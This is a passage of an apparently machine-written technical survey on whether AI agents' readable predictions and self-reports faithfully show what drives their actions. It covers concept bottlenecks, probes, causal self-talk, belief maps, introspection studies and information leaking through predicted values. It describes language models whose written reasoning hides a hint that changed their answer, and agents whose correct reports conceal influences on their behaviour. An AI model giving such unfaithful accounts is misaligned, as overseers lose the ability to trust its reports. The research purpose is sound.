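# Whether an agent's readable predictions show what drives its actions

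## Agents that output readable predictions, and what it means for them to be faithful

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program playing a video game, a robot crossing a warehouse or a self-driving car in traffic. Its policy is the part that turns observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in raw input, such as the last few video frames, and outputs a probability for each available action. Most of the agents below were trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and a training program adjusts the network's internal weights to favour those that earned reward. Nothing in this procedure makes the numbers inside the network correspond to anything people have a word for, so an operator can't find out why a robot turned left by looking at them.

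One remedy is to give the network a prediction head, a second kind of output that designers train to be readable by people. Each readable quantity it outputs is called a concept. Many concepts are plain facts about the scene, such as an object's colour or position, which are the examples in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues trained robots to play tag and had each one predict, among other things, whether an opponent was within tagging range and which strategy the other team was following.

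Other heads predict the results of an action. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) changed game-playing agents to output each of the next rewards they expect, rather than only a total. In their example, a drone can fly down past four coins or up to a treasure chest. The predicted totals are similar, 3.52 and 3.26, but the separate predictions show four small rewards arriving soon on the lower route and one large reward arriving late on the upper route. Some heads write sentences, as in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021).

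These outputs explain an agent's action only if the action depended on them. When a robot predicts an obstacle and then turns, the network that made the prediction may have turned the robot because of something else in the camera image, which isn't in any head's output.

### Training an agent to report concepts

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights so that a number, the loss, gets smaller. To add a prediction head, designers add a second term to the loss the agent already has:

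L = L_task + λ · L_concept

The task loss falls as the agent earns more reward. The concept loss adds up the gaps between the predicted and correct values of all the concepts. The weight λ sets how much accurate predictions matter relative to reward. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained agents with this loss, using squared error for numeric concepts and a penalty on confident wrong answers for yes-or-no concepts.

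λ has no natural value. Grupen used 0.1 for agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which studied image classifiers rather than agents, used 1 for grading arthritis in knee x-rays and 0.01 for identifying bird species. In both cases, Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping the concepts accurate. Both terms of the loss affect the same weights, so training on the task can change the predictions too. Koh and colleagues consider this an advantage because the network can refine its version of a concept to suit the task. But it could also mislead someone reading the predictions, because a refined "obstacle" may come to represent more than obstacles. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training the concept part on labels and training the part that chooses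 actions while the concept part is frozen, so the task doesn't directly change the predictions.

The concept loss needs correct values to compare with, and these labels can be hard to get. In a simulator they take little effort. Ye and colleagues read them from the source code in three simple environments, and for the Atari game Boxing they took object positions from the game's memory, which made the labels slightly noisy. Zabounidis and colleagues assumed an expert who supplies a function from observations to concept values. Outside a simulator, someone has to label the situations the agent encounters, and there may be millions or billions of them in training. Ye and colleagues therefore requested labels only where several copies of the concept predictor disagreed. With perfect labels, they needed at most 500 in three environments and at most 5,000 in two harder ones, without loss of reward.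 They also tried using GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can answer questions about images, to produce the labels, and it worked well in some environments and poorly in others.

An existing network can be adapted to output readable predictions. Koh and colleagues resized one of a network's layers to have as many units as there are concepts, then trained the network with the concept loss. Towers and colleagues used finished Atari agents as teachers. The retrained agent learns from the teacher's recorded play and is penalized for departing from the teacher's choices. This method needs no human labels because the game supplies the rewards that the head must predict. The retrained agents played about as well as the originals, but their explanations may not apply to the originals, because two agents with the same scores can choose actions for different reasons.

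### Three layouts

The loss determines what the head is trained to predict, but whether the policy uses those predictions depends on how the network's parts are connected. Here, x is the observation, h is the internal state that the network computes from x, ĉ is the set of predictions, and a is the action.

The simplest arrangement puts the head beside the policy:

ĉ ← h → a

In some agents, the prediction head and the policy both take the internal state as input, and neither receives the other's output. The agent in *Tell me why!* is built this way. During training, its simulator supplies sentences of explanation, and learning to predict them improves the internal state that the policy also uses. The agent does not need the explanations after training. Such a head can therefore change what an agent learns, even though the head's output does not affect the agent's actions.

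In a bottleneck, the policy computes the action from the predictions and nothing else:

h → ĉ → a

Koh and colleagues studied this design in classifiers, and Grupen applied it to agents. Heads that predict outcomes can sit in the same position. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) builds predicted outcomes into the values by which the agent ranks its actions, on the ground that an explanation of a preference is sound only if the agent forms the preference from the predictions. The agents of Towers and colleagues add up the predicted rewards for each action and take the action with the largest sum. If some predicted reward moved from the second step to the fourth and the total stayed the same, the agent would make the same choice. The timing of the rewards is the most informative part of the explanation to a reader, but it doesn't affect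 the choice once the predictions are made.

The third layout is a bottleneck with a side channel, a path by which information reaches the action without passing through the predictions:

h → (ĉ, r) → a

The extra values r carry whatever training puts there. Zabounidis and colleagues add these values, which they call a residual, because a strict bottleneck works only if the concepts have high completeness, meaning that their true values are enough to determine the right action, but experts can seldom list everything that matters. Zabounidis and colleagues also conjecture that a policy relies less on its concepts when the residual has more capacity.

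Designers may give up the strict bottleneck to gain accuracy. On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues measured error rates of 19.9 percent for a jointly trained bottleneck, 17.5 percent for an ordinary classifier and 16.2 percent for a classifier with the concept head beside it. On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck did slightly better than both alternatives. Radiologists use the x-ray concepts to assign the grade, which may be why forcing everything through those concepts did not reduce accuracy.

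### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

All three layouts can produce reports that sound right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust the forecast for the wrong reasons, which may be worse than having no explanation.

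Human approval can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights parts of a text as the reasons for its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users do better with this system because they learn to distrust answers when punctuation is highlighted, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides.

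Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put hints into questions for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models do not act in an environment, but they can fail in the same way: the answer changes to match the hint, while the written reasoning barely changes and never mentions it. Among questions where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

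A policy with a bottleneck has to act on its own readable estimates, so Grupen calls it intrinsically interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against taking that phrase at face value, because a claim of intrinsic interpretability needs the same tests as any other explanation. Their caution is justified, since the architecture guarantees that the action follows from the predicted values but not that those values represent the concepts they are labeled with.

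Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will miss something on some input, and a single counterexample is a poor reason to discard it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts this and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to fail. Such a check concerns what would happen if someone altered the state that the explanation describes. Researchers still lack an agreed check for language models in general. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Agents with prediction heads are somewhat easier to examine, because the prediction is at a known place in the network and an experimenter can overwrite it.

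Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) define two kinds of faithfulness in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*. Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which an agent's behaviour agrees with its predictions when nobody interferes. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the behaviour changes to match a new value when someone overwrites a prediction. Their test agent searches a simulated building for a duck with a given name tag and predicts which room the duck is in. To measure correlational faithfulness, they compared the predicted room with the room the agent entered next. To measure causal faithfulness, they replaced the predicted room with a different one chosen at random and checked whether the agent went there.

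An agent's readable predictions can match its actions every time without influencing them. This can happen when a separate output head makes the predictions from the same internal state that the policy uses to choose actions. Overwriting the head's output cannot change the action, because the policy does not take that output as input. Roy and colleagues write that such a head shows whether information is "present" in the agent, but not whether the agent uses it. Their remedy, causal self-talk, trains the agent to use its own reports as input. Predictions are causally faithful when they influence the agent's actions, which is a stronger property than agreement. It matters most in unfamiliar situations, where past agreement may not continue.

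This kind of intervention changes a value inside the network, not anything in the outside world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Suppose swelling accompanies severe arthritis but does not cause it. A model may still rely heavily on its prediction of swelling to grade the arthritis, so overwriting that prediction will change the grade, even though inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis. Causal faithfulness concerns only how the prediction affects the model's output.

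### Entropy and mutual information

An agent can act on an overwritten prediction and still respond to other things that it never reports. Finding these influences requires measuring how much of the action the predictions account for, which can be done with tools from information theory.

Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone has looked at it. The usual unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and two independent fair coins have two. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a quantity that can take only one value has none. For an action A the formula is

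H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible actions and p(a) is the probability of each. The conditional entropy H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, for someone who knows C.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C)

The mutual information between C and A is the number of bits by which learning C reduces uncertainty about the action A, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Learning A reduces uncertainty about C by the same amount, so the measure cannot show which of them influences the other, or whether a third thing influences both. The conditional form, I(X; A | C), measures how much learning the observation X reduces uncertainty about the action for someone who already knows C. If C is what a person reads from the agent and this quantity is above zero, the observation contains information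 about the action that the person does not get from C.

Jia and colleagues use these measures to split faithfulness into three conditions, with the prompt P in place of the observation, the written reasoning as C and the answer as A. The reasoning should leave little doubt about the answer, so H(A | C) should be low. The prompt should add almost nothing once one has the reasoning, so I(P; A | C) should be near zero. And changing the reasoning should change the answer, which nobody can establish from transcripts alone. None of the conditions implies the others. (Jia and colleagues call the second condition completeness. The completeness of a set of concepts, as defined above, is closer to their first, which they call sufficiency.)

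### The corridor robot

In an invented example that combines these ideas, a robot drives along a corridor, and its only prediction head outputs "obstacle: yes" or "obstacle: no". There is an obstacle with probability one half and, independently, the floor is wet with probability one half. The robot behaves as follows.

| Obstacle | Floor | Report | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | wet | obstacle: yes | stop |
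| yes | dry | obstacle: yes | stop |
| no | wet | obstacle: no | go slowly |
| no | dry | obstacle: no | go at full speed |

Suppose that the report is always correct. Anyone who watches the robot for a week will find the report correlationally faithful, because the robot stops at every "yes" and moves at every "no". The report may also be causally faithful, if overwriting a "no" with a "yes" makes the robot stop. But when the corridor is clear, the robot's speed depends only on the floor, which the report doesn't include.

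How information about the wet floor gets from the camera to the wheels depends on the architecture. If the prediction head sits beside the policy, the information can go straight from the internal state to the action. If there is a side channel, it can go through that. With a strict bottleneck, it can only go through the prediction. If the head passed on only a yes or no about the obstacle, the robot couldn't tell a wet floor from a dry one. But a network normally passes on a number, such as 0.1 or 0.2 where the display shows "no", and that number can carry information about the floor as well as the obstacle.

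## Predictions read out beside the policy

When a prediction head sits beside the policy, overwriting its output doesn't change the action, however accurate the head is. In the corridor robot, an accurate head would show that the internal state h contains enough information to tell whether there is an obstacle, but not that the policy uses that information.

### Information that is present and information that is used

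The same gap appears with probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a finished network to test whether those states contain some property. A head beside the policy does the same job, but designers usually train it together with the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, gives two reasons why an accurate probe may reveal little about behaviour. The probe may have picked up something that is only correlated with the property, as a word's frequency is correlated with its part of speech, or the later layers of the network may never use the property.

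Probes can find information that a model does not use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model that counts objects but does not act. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the internal state that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts with values from another run no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

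Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar mismatch in an agent. A language model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small text maze. At each step it saw the whole maze, wrote out some reasoning and chose one of four directions. Before the reasoning, probes decoded whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open with 100 percent accuracy, and they placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5 percent of the time. After the reasoning, the position probe's accuracy was only 60.8 percent, but the actions fitted the decoded information better. The average difference in value between the chosen action and the best action for the decoded state fell from 0.467 to 0.268, using values inferred from the agent's own choices. In three cases they describe, the model correctly answered in a separate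 query that a direction was blocked, but chose that direction anyway.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the actions. Adding a direction associated with a particular action to the internal state produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Appending a sentence to the reasoning that said the agent's second choice was correct worked far better. It switched the preferred action every time when the model gave its first choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. The reasoning text is an input to the step that picks the action, but the answers to separate queries are not. Okcu and colleagues point out that the failed edits to the internal state don't prove that the model doesn't use the information, since other edits might have worked.

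A probe can be accurate because of information that is already in the prompt. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), probes predicted whether a language-model agent would ask a question or act, and scored close to 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier given only the prompt's content, such as its words and the number of distractors, scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on one family of models. Some of the features a probe uses do drive behaviour, though. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the features that only the probe used from those that the model used too. Removing the features only the probe used changed its readout but not the model's behaviour, while removing the shared features flipped the model's output much more often. The two groups could not be told apart from the probe's weights alone.

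### Feeding the prediction back into the agent

Overwriting a prediction can change the action only if a path runs from the prediction to the policy. In 2022, Roy and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether adding such a path is enough.

Their duck-search task, DaxDucks, has a central room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. One duck stands in each outer room. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent starts in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." It can read a duck's tag only by entering the room and looking at the duck. Touching any duck ends the trial, with a reward if the tag is right, and the agent returns to the centre for a new instruction. Before each new trial, there is a one in ten chance that the tags move to different ducks. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, so an agent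 that remembers which tag is where earns much more than one that searches again every trial.

The agent's memory at step t, m_t, serves as the internal state h. At each step the network combines the memory with the new observation, and the policy chooses a movement from the result. A decoder, Roy and colleagues' term for a prediction head, turns the memory into a message z_t. In the main version, the message has four parts, each giving the predicted room of one tag. For each tag, the decoder computes a probability for every room and samples one room from those probabilities. Roy and colleagues trained the decoder on the true locations.

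With an ordinary decoder, the message goes nowhere. In the re-routed version, it becomes an input to the next memory update:

m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t)

The path now exists, but training gives the network no reason to use it. The decoder computed the message from m_t, and m_t is already an input to the same update. If D stands for the locations of the tags, then

I(D; z_t | m_t) = 0

The message adds no information about the ducks beyond what the memory holds. It is a worse source than the memory because of the random draw. If the memory supports a 70 percent probability that the dax is in the red room, the message names some other room three times in ten. A network that learns to ignore the message loses nothing, and the experiments confirmed this.

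### Causal self-talk

Roy and colleagues' solution was to pair the message with a memory that lacks the information. During training, they replaced the current memory with one from an earlier moment t′ in the same episode and kept the current message:

m′_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_{t′})

Suppose the agent has found the gavagai in the blue room, and the training program then resets its memory to the start of the episode. The agent is in the central room, where it can't see any tags. Only the message can direct it to the blue room, so a network that uses the message now does better than one that doesn't. Roy and colleagues call this method causal self-talk, because the agent in effect sends messages to its earlier self.

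The reset makes the message necessary, but training also requires a definition of a good response to it, and Roy and colleagues tried three.

In the reward variant, the resets happen while the agent is acting, with 3 percent probability at each step. The agent continues from the altered memory, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network to maximize reward. This training requires extra experience in the environment.

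The memory-reconstruction variant works on recordings of past play. It penalizes the distance between the memory that results from the reset and the memory the agent really had:

L_MR = ‖m′_{t+1} − m_{t+1}‖²

The policy-distillation variant also uses recordings, but it compares actions. Here π is the agent's original distribution over actions and π′ is the distribution after the reset:

L_PD = Σ_{Δ>0} γ(Δ) · D_KL(π_{t+Δ} ‖ π′_{t+Δ})

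D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The factor γ(Δ) sets the weight of each later step. Roy and colleagues weighted all steps equally and stopped the sum at the end of randomly chosen blocks, which averaged about 33 steps.

The policy-distillation loss requires a message to restore what the agent was going to do, including its mistakes, while the reward variant only requires the message to be useful. In DaxDucks, the most useful thing to say about a tag is its true location, but Roy and colleagues warn that honesty and reward may not coincide as closely elsewhere.

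Memory reconstruction has a more general weakness that has since appeared in natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes an internal state in words and another rebuilds the state from the description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that this objective does not force the description to be faithful, and proposes training the described model itself so that others can decode it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* explains that a text can identify a state and still describe it wrongly, much as an inaccurate but unique nickname can identify a person. Causal self-talk has some protection against this because the training labels tie each message to the true rooms.

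### What happened when the messages changed

Roy and colleagues compared each agent's messages with the room it entered next (a correlational measure), and then injected messages naming a random room at the start of each trial (a causal measure). With four outer rooms, chance is 25 percent on both measures. They plotted averages over several training runs per method but did not give the values, so the table describes their findings in words.

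| Method | Correlational, four-part message | Causal, four-part message | Causal, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | similar to the others | chance, by construction | chance, by construction |
| Re-routed decoder | similar to the others | barely above chance | below the reward variant |
| Self-talk, reward | similar to the others | large gain | largest gain |
| Self-talk, policy distillation | similar to the others | large gain | moderate gain |
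| Self-talk, memory reconstruction | similar to the others | large gain | no gain, or harm to the policy |

An observer who only compared these agents' messages with their movements would have seen little difference between the agents. They all also earned similarly high rewards.

The last column comes from agents whose messages were sentences of the form "The gavagai is in the blue room." Their results were weaker overall. Roy and colleagues suggest this may be because a sentence covers only the tag in the current instruction, while the four-part message covers every tag.

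They also shuffled the tags before every trial, so that the agent's memory was of little use, and injected messages giving the correct location to help it. The self-talk agents used this information to earn reward, most effectively in the reward variant. The agents therefore used the injected messages according to their meaning, rather than only being disturbed by them.

Every reset in the experiments went back to the start of the episode, t′ = 0, when the memory is blank, so an experimenter has to blank the memory for an injected message to work properly. The experiments therefore show that the agent can act on its message when it has nothing else to go on. In normal operation, the memory is intact and contains the same information, so the policy may still be acting on the memory directly, without using the message.

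Resetting to a blank memory also means that the message has to hold everything relevant to the agent's behaviour. Four room names are enough for DaxDucks, but a household robot would have to fit every unfinished chore into its message or lose track of it. Roy and colleagues propose, but did not test, resetting the memory to its state at some point after the start instead, so that the agent learns to combine a message with a partly informed memory. A 5,000-step episode has about 12.5 million pairs of a later and an earlier moment to use for this, compared with 5,000 possible resets to the start.

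### Expected futures learned from the same updates

A readable output can also describe an agent accurately without influencing it, if the same calculations produce both the output and the values the agent uses to choose actions. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) built explanations this way to show which future an agent expects when it picks an action.

Their agents use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The value is the total future reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the tabular form of the method, the agent stores a separate number for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves the number towards the reward r it has just received plus the value of the best next action, a*, in the new state s′:

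Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a*)]

Here α is the size of the adjustment and γ is the discount on later rewards.

A finished Q-table does not show what the agent expected to happen. Yau and colleagues prove this with a fork in which both branches lead to a reward of 2. The value at the fork is 2 whichever branch the agent expects to take, so the route can't be recovered from that number afterwards and has to be recorded during training.

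They therefore keep a second table, the belief map H. For each state and action, H(s, a) lists how often the agent expects to visit every other pair of state and action from then on, with the same discount. Its update copies the one for Q:

H(s, a) ← (1 − α) · H(s, a) + α · [1_{s,a} + γ · H(s′, a*)]

The term 1_{s,a} counts one visit to the current pair. It takes the place of the reward.

If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, then Q(s, a) is exactly the sum of the expected visits in H(s, a), each multiplied by its reward. The proof is by induction. The two quantities are equal at the start because both are zero. Each update preserves this equality because it mixes the old entries of both tables in the same proportions, and when it adds a visit to H, it adds the reward for that visit to Q.

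Suppose an agent can go right into a doorway and then enter a room for a reward of 10, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. After the first update for entering, the map holds 0.5 of a visit and the value is 5. After the next update for going right, the map holds 0.25 of a visit to the entering step, and the value is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. If the value of going right had started at 1 instead of 0, it would now be 3, and the map would account for only 2.5 of it. In a table, further updates shrink this gap until it is negligible.

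Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, and the proof no longer applies. Yau and colleagues note that networks begin with random weights, so the value network and the map network are inconsistent from the start. The induction step also fails, because adjusting a network's weights for one state changes its output for others, and the two networks won't change in the same way. In the paper's pole-balancing task, they even had different sizes. Both networks can still approach the right answer with enough training. In a task where a taxi collects a passenger, the deep agent's maps were similar to the tabular agent's but fuzzier.

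The maps helped explain mistakes. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. Its map showed that it stopped drawing cards too early because it greatly overestimated how often another card would take it over 21. Simulating future games would have missed this, because a simulation shows what will happen rather than what the agent learned to expect.

The belief map would nevertheless fail Roy and colleagues' causal test. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q, so overwriting H doesn't change the action. The map is connected to the action only by an equation, which is strict only for tables and constrains the map loosely. In the pole-balancing task, the map for one action has 324 entries, and the check compares only their reward-weighted sum with a single number. A network could therefore learn a map with the wrong states that still gives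 the right sum. Yau and colleagues warn that their method might attribute the wrong intention to a deep agent, and that people could then blame or "correct" it for something it wasn't doing.

Recent coding agents state expected outcomes in text. *ANTE* (2026) trains an agent to write a forecast just before each command, including whether a particular test will pass and whether the command will run without an error. The training program then checks the forecast against what happened. The model can use the forecast when writing the command, since the forecast comes first in the same message. But the model also has the rest of the conversation, so the forecast may be as redundant as the message in a re-routed decoder. Even an accurate forecast doesn't show whether the model used it. Testing that would require changing "fail" to "pass" in the forecast and seeing whether the command changes. *Do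 Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets the same kind of test for the stated manoeuvres of driving models.

### Language models that report on themselves

Since 2025, researchers have tried training language models to describe their own preferences, habits and internal states. These descriptions could be accurate without depending on the states they describe. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing when an intervention changes a model's state and separately causes the model to report the change correctly. For example, training might teach a model to choose quiet appliances and separately teach it to say that it likes them.

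Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a shared mechanism. They trained a model to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with random hidden preferences over five attributes such as noise and price. They never trained it to state these preferences. The model made good decisions well before it gave accurate reports. Partway through training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights had a correlation of 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

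Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair decided equally well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to deciding and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. An intervention also supported the finding that the patterns were more similar in accurate reporters. When the researchers switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other, the accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer weight matrices to recover the same share of the effect.

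This is good evidence that the decisions and the reports had a common cause. It does not show that the reports influenced the decisions, since the model produced them in separate conversations. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't certify an individual model, and a low score is only weak evidence against one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some low scorers may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are accurate for unrelated reasons.

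Causal experiments can also supply the correct answers for training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a model's internal state and recorded how its answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the results. The copy described the outcome exactly right in 64.0 percent of cases, compared with 54.1 percent for a different model with the same training and 5.0 percent for the original model without it. These reports are about causes, but a separate network produces them and the original stays fixed, so rewriting a report can't change the original's behaviour. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes uses people must always check such reports by more rigorous methods.

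*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) trains the deciding model itself by changing a factor in the prompt, checking whether the decision flips, and rewarding the model for mentioning the factor if and only if the decision flipped. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report habits they learned in earlier training, but leaves open whether they consult anything internal to do so.

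A stricter test changes the model's internal state without changing the text. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept to a model's internal state at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked the model which position had changed, if any. Three models named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing among the positions. They traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The first group affects whether the model reports a change, and the second affects which position it names. Resetting the first group to its normal values suppressed the reports even when the second group still carried the location.

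These reports depend on the internal change, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) conclude in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that they may reflect a general sensitivity to something unusual. The study added trials in which the prompt alone steered the model towards a concept and nobody tampered with its internal state. Four models often reported tampering anyway.

A state can also drive behaviour without appearing in the model's report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state associated with pain into language models. It changed their behaviour, and probes could still detect it at the point where the models formed their answers. After training, the models could name it without error. Yet when the experimenters simply asked, the models reported it no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

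## Information hidden inside the predicted values

The corridor robot shows how a strict bottleneck can leak information. Suppose its designers rebuild it so that the policy receives only the head's estimated probability of an obstacle, and the operator's display rounds that probability to yes or no.

| Obstacle | Floor | Head's output | Display | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | wet or dry | 0.9 | obstacle: yes | stop |
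| no | wet | 0.2 | obstacle: no | go slowly |
| no | dry | 0.1 | obstacle: no | go at full speed |

The displayed prediction is always correct and still causally faithful. But the policy uses the value 0.2 as a sign that the floor is wet, and the operator never learns that the floor affects the agent's actions.

The robot's action has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing whether there is really an obstacle removes one bit, and the unrounded number removes the remaining half. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as this remainder, the information that the predicted values Ĉ give about the output to someone who already knows the true values C:

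I(A; Ĉ | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | Ĉ, C) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits

The concept loss does little to prevent this. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. In a clear corridor, the loss is 0.105 for an output of 0.1 and 0.223 for an output of 0.2. Clear, wet corridors make up a quarter of all cases, so using 0.2 for them raises the average concept loss by only 0.029. If the task loss scores the policy's choice of action in the same way, a policy that can't distinguish wet floors from dry ones has an average task loss of 0.347 nats, or half a bit. The leak removes this loss, so it lowers the total loss for any λ below about 12, and the values mentioned earlier ran from 0.01 to 1. A larger λ might not prevent the leak either, because outputs of 0.10 and 0.11 would convey the same half bit while adding only a tenth as much concept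 loss.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Whether training rewards the head for encoding the floor depends on the training procedure. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures for classifiers in which one part, g, turns the input into predicted concepts and another, f, turns those concepts into the output.

| Training | What shapes g | What f learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | concept labels and the task loss | g's predictions |
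| Sequential | concept labels only | g's predictions |
| Independent | concept labels only | the true concept values |

In use, f receives g's predictions in all three cases.

Under joint training, the task loss can push the output of the robot's head towards 0.2 on wet floors. Sequential training removes that push because the head is fully trained before the policy starts to learn. But wet floors reflect light, so a head trained only to predict obstacles may still give a slightly higher number there, and the policy can then learn to slow down at 0.2. Under independent training, the policy receives only 0 and 1 as inputs while it learns, so it doesn't learn to associate 0.2 with wet floors.

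An agent can train independently only with a source of true concept values throughout training, such as a simulator. The alternating method of Ye and colleagues is closer to sequential training, because the policy learns from a frozen concept part. Grupen trained agents jointly, compared them with sequentially trained ones, and concluded that the joint agents did not gain an unfair advantage by "hacking" their concept estimates. That comparison can reveal leaks caused by the task loss, but not leaks that can occur under both procedures.

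### Leakage without pressure from the task

In 2021, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak extra information through the predicted concepts. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the images, so both concepts were always false and their true values gave no information about the answer. A classifier that used only those values would score 50 percent. They trained the concept part first, froze it, and then trained the second part on the concept probabilities, which let the model score 69 percent.

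The probabilities were informative because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. Two images can both be clearly "not a four" and still lie at different distances from that boundary. The two concept outputs correlated at −0.72 and −0.67 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted odd or even with 86 percent accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect geometrically, as the concept part projecting the data onto a few dimensions while preserving some of its structure.

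The concepts don't even need to mean anything. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each "concept" as which side of a boundary an image fell on. They then predicted whether the digit was odd or even from these yes-or-no values, and separately from a network's unrounded estimates of them.

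| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from unrounded estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that saw the pixels scored 99 percent. The advantage of leaving the values unrounded, which is the gap between the columns, grew from 3.4 to 14.1 percentage points as the list got longer. The yes-or-no column shows a different problem. A long list of concepts can identify something that none of them names, and a hundred meaningless facts, all correctly reported, were enough to reach 78 percent. A robot that reports doors, shelves and lamps might give its policy enough information to work out which corridor it is in, and the policy might act on that.

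How much hidden information the predicted values carry depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In a small artificial dataset, the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5 percent accuracy, while the predicted ones reached 95.9 percent. When Mahinpei and colleagues mapped the predicted values into the range from 0 to 1, their accuracy fell to 89.5 percent. A high task score is therefore weak evidence that the chosen concepts matter for the task.

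Newer classifiers can leak in the same way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained several models on concept labels shuffled among the images, so the labels held no information about the image or the answer. One of them, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final part read continuous concept values. The study's own model showed no sign of leakage.

### Missing concepts and joint training

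Joint training can gain much more from a leak when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent random numbers and trained a network to predict whether at least two of them were positive. The natural concepts are the signs of the three numbers, but the researchers provided labels for only two of them in the bottleneck. Those two signs determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ, the answer depends on the third sign. Each case occurs half the time, so predictions based only on the true values of the two concepts can be at most 75 percent accurate.

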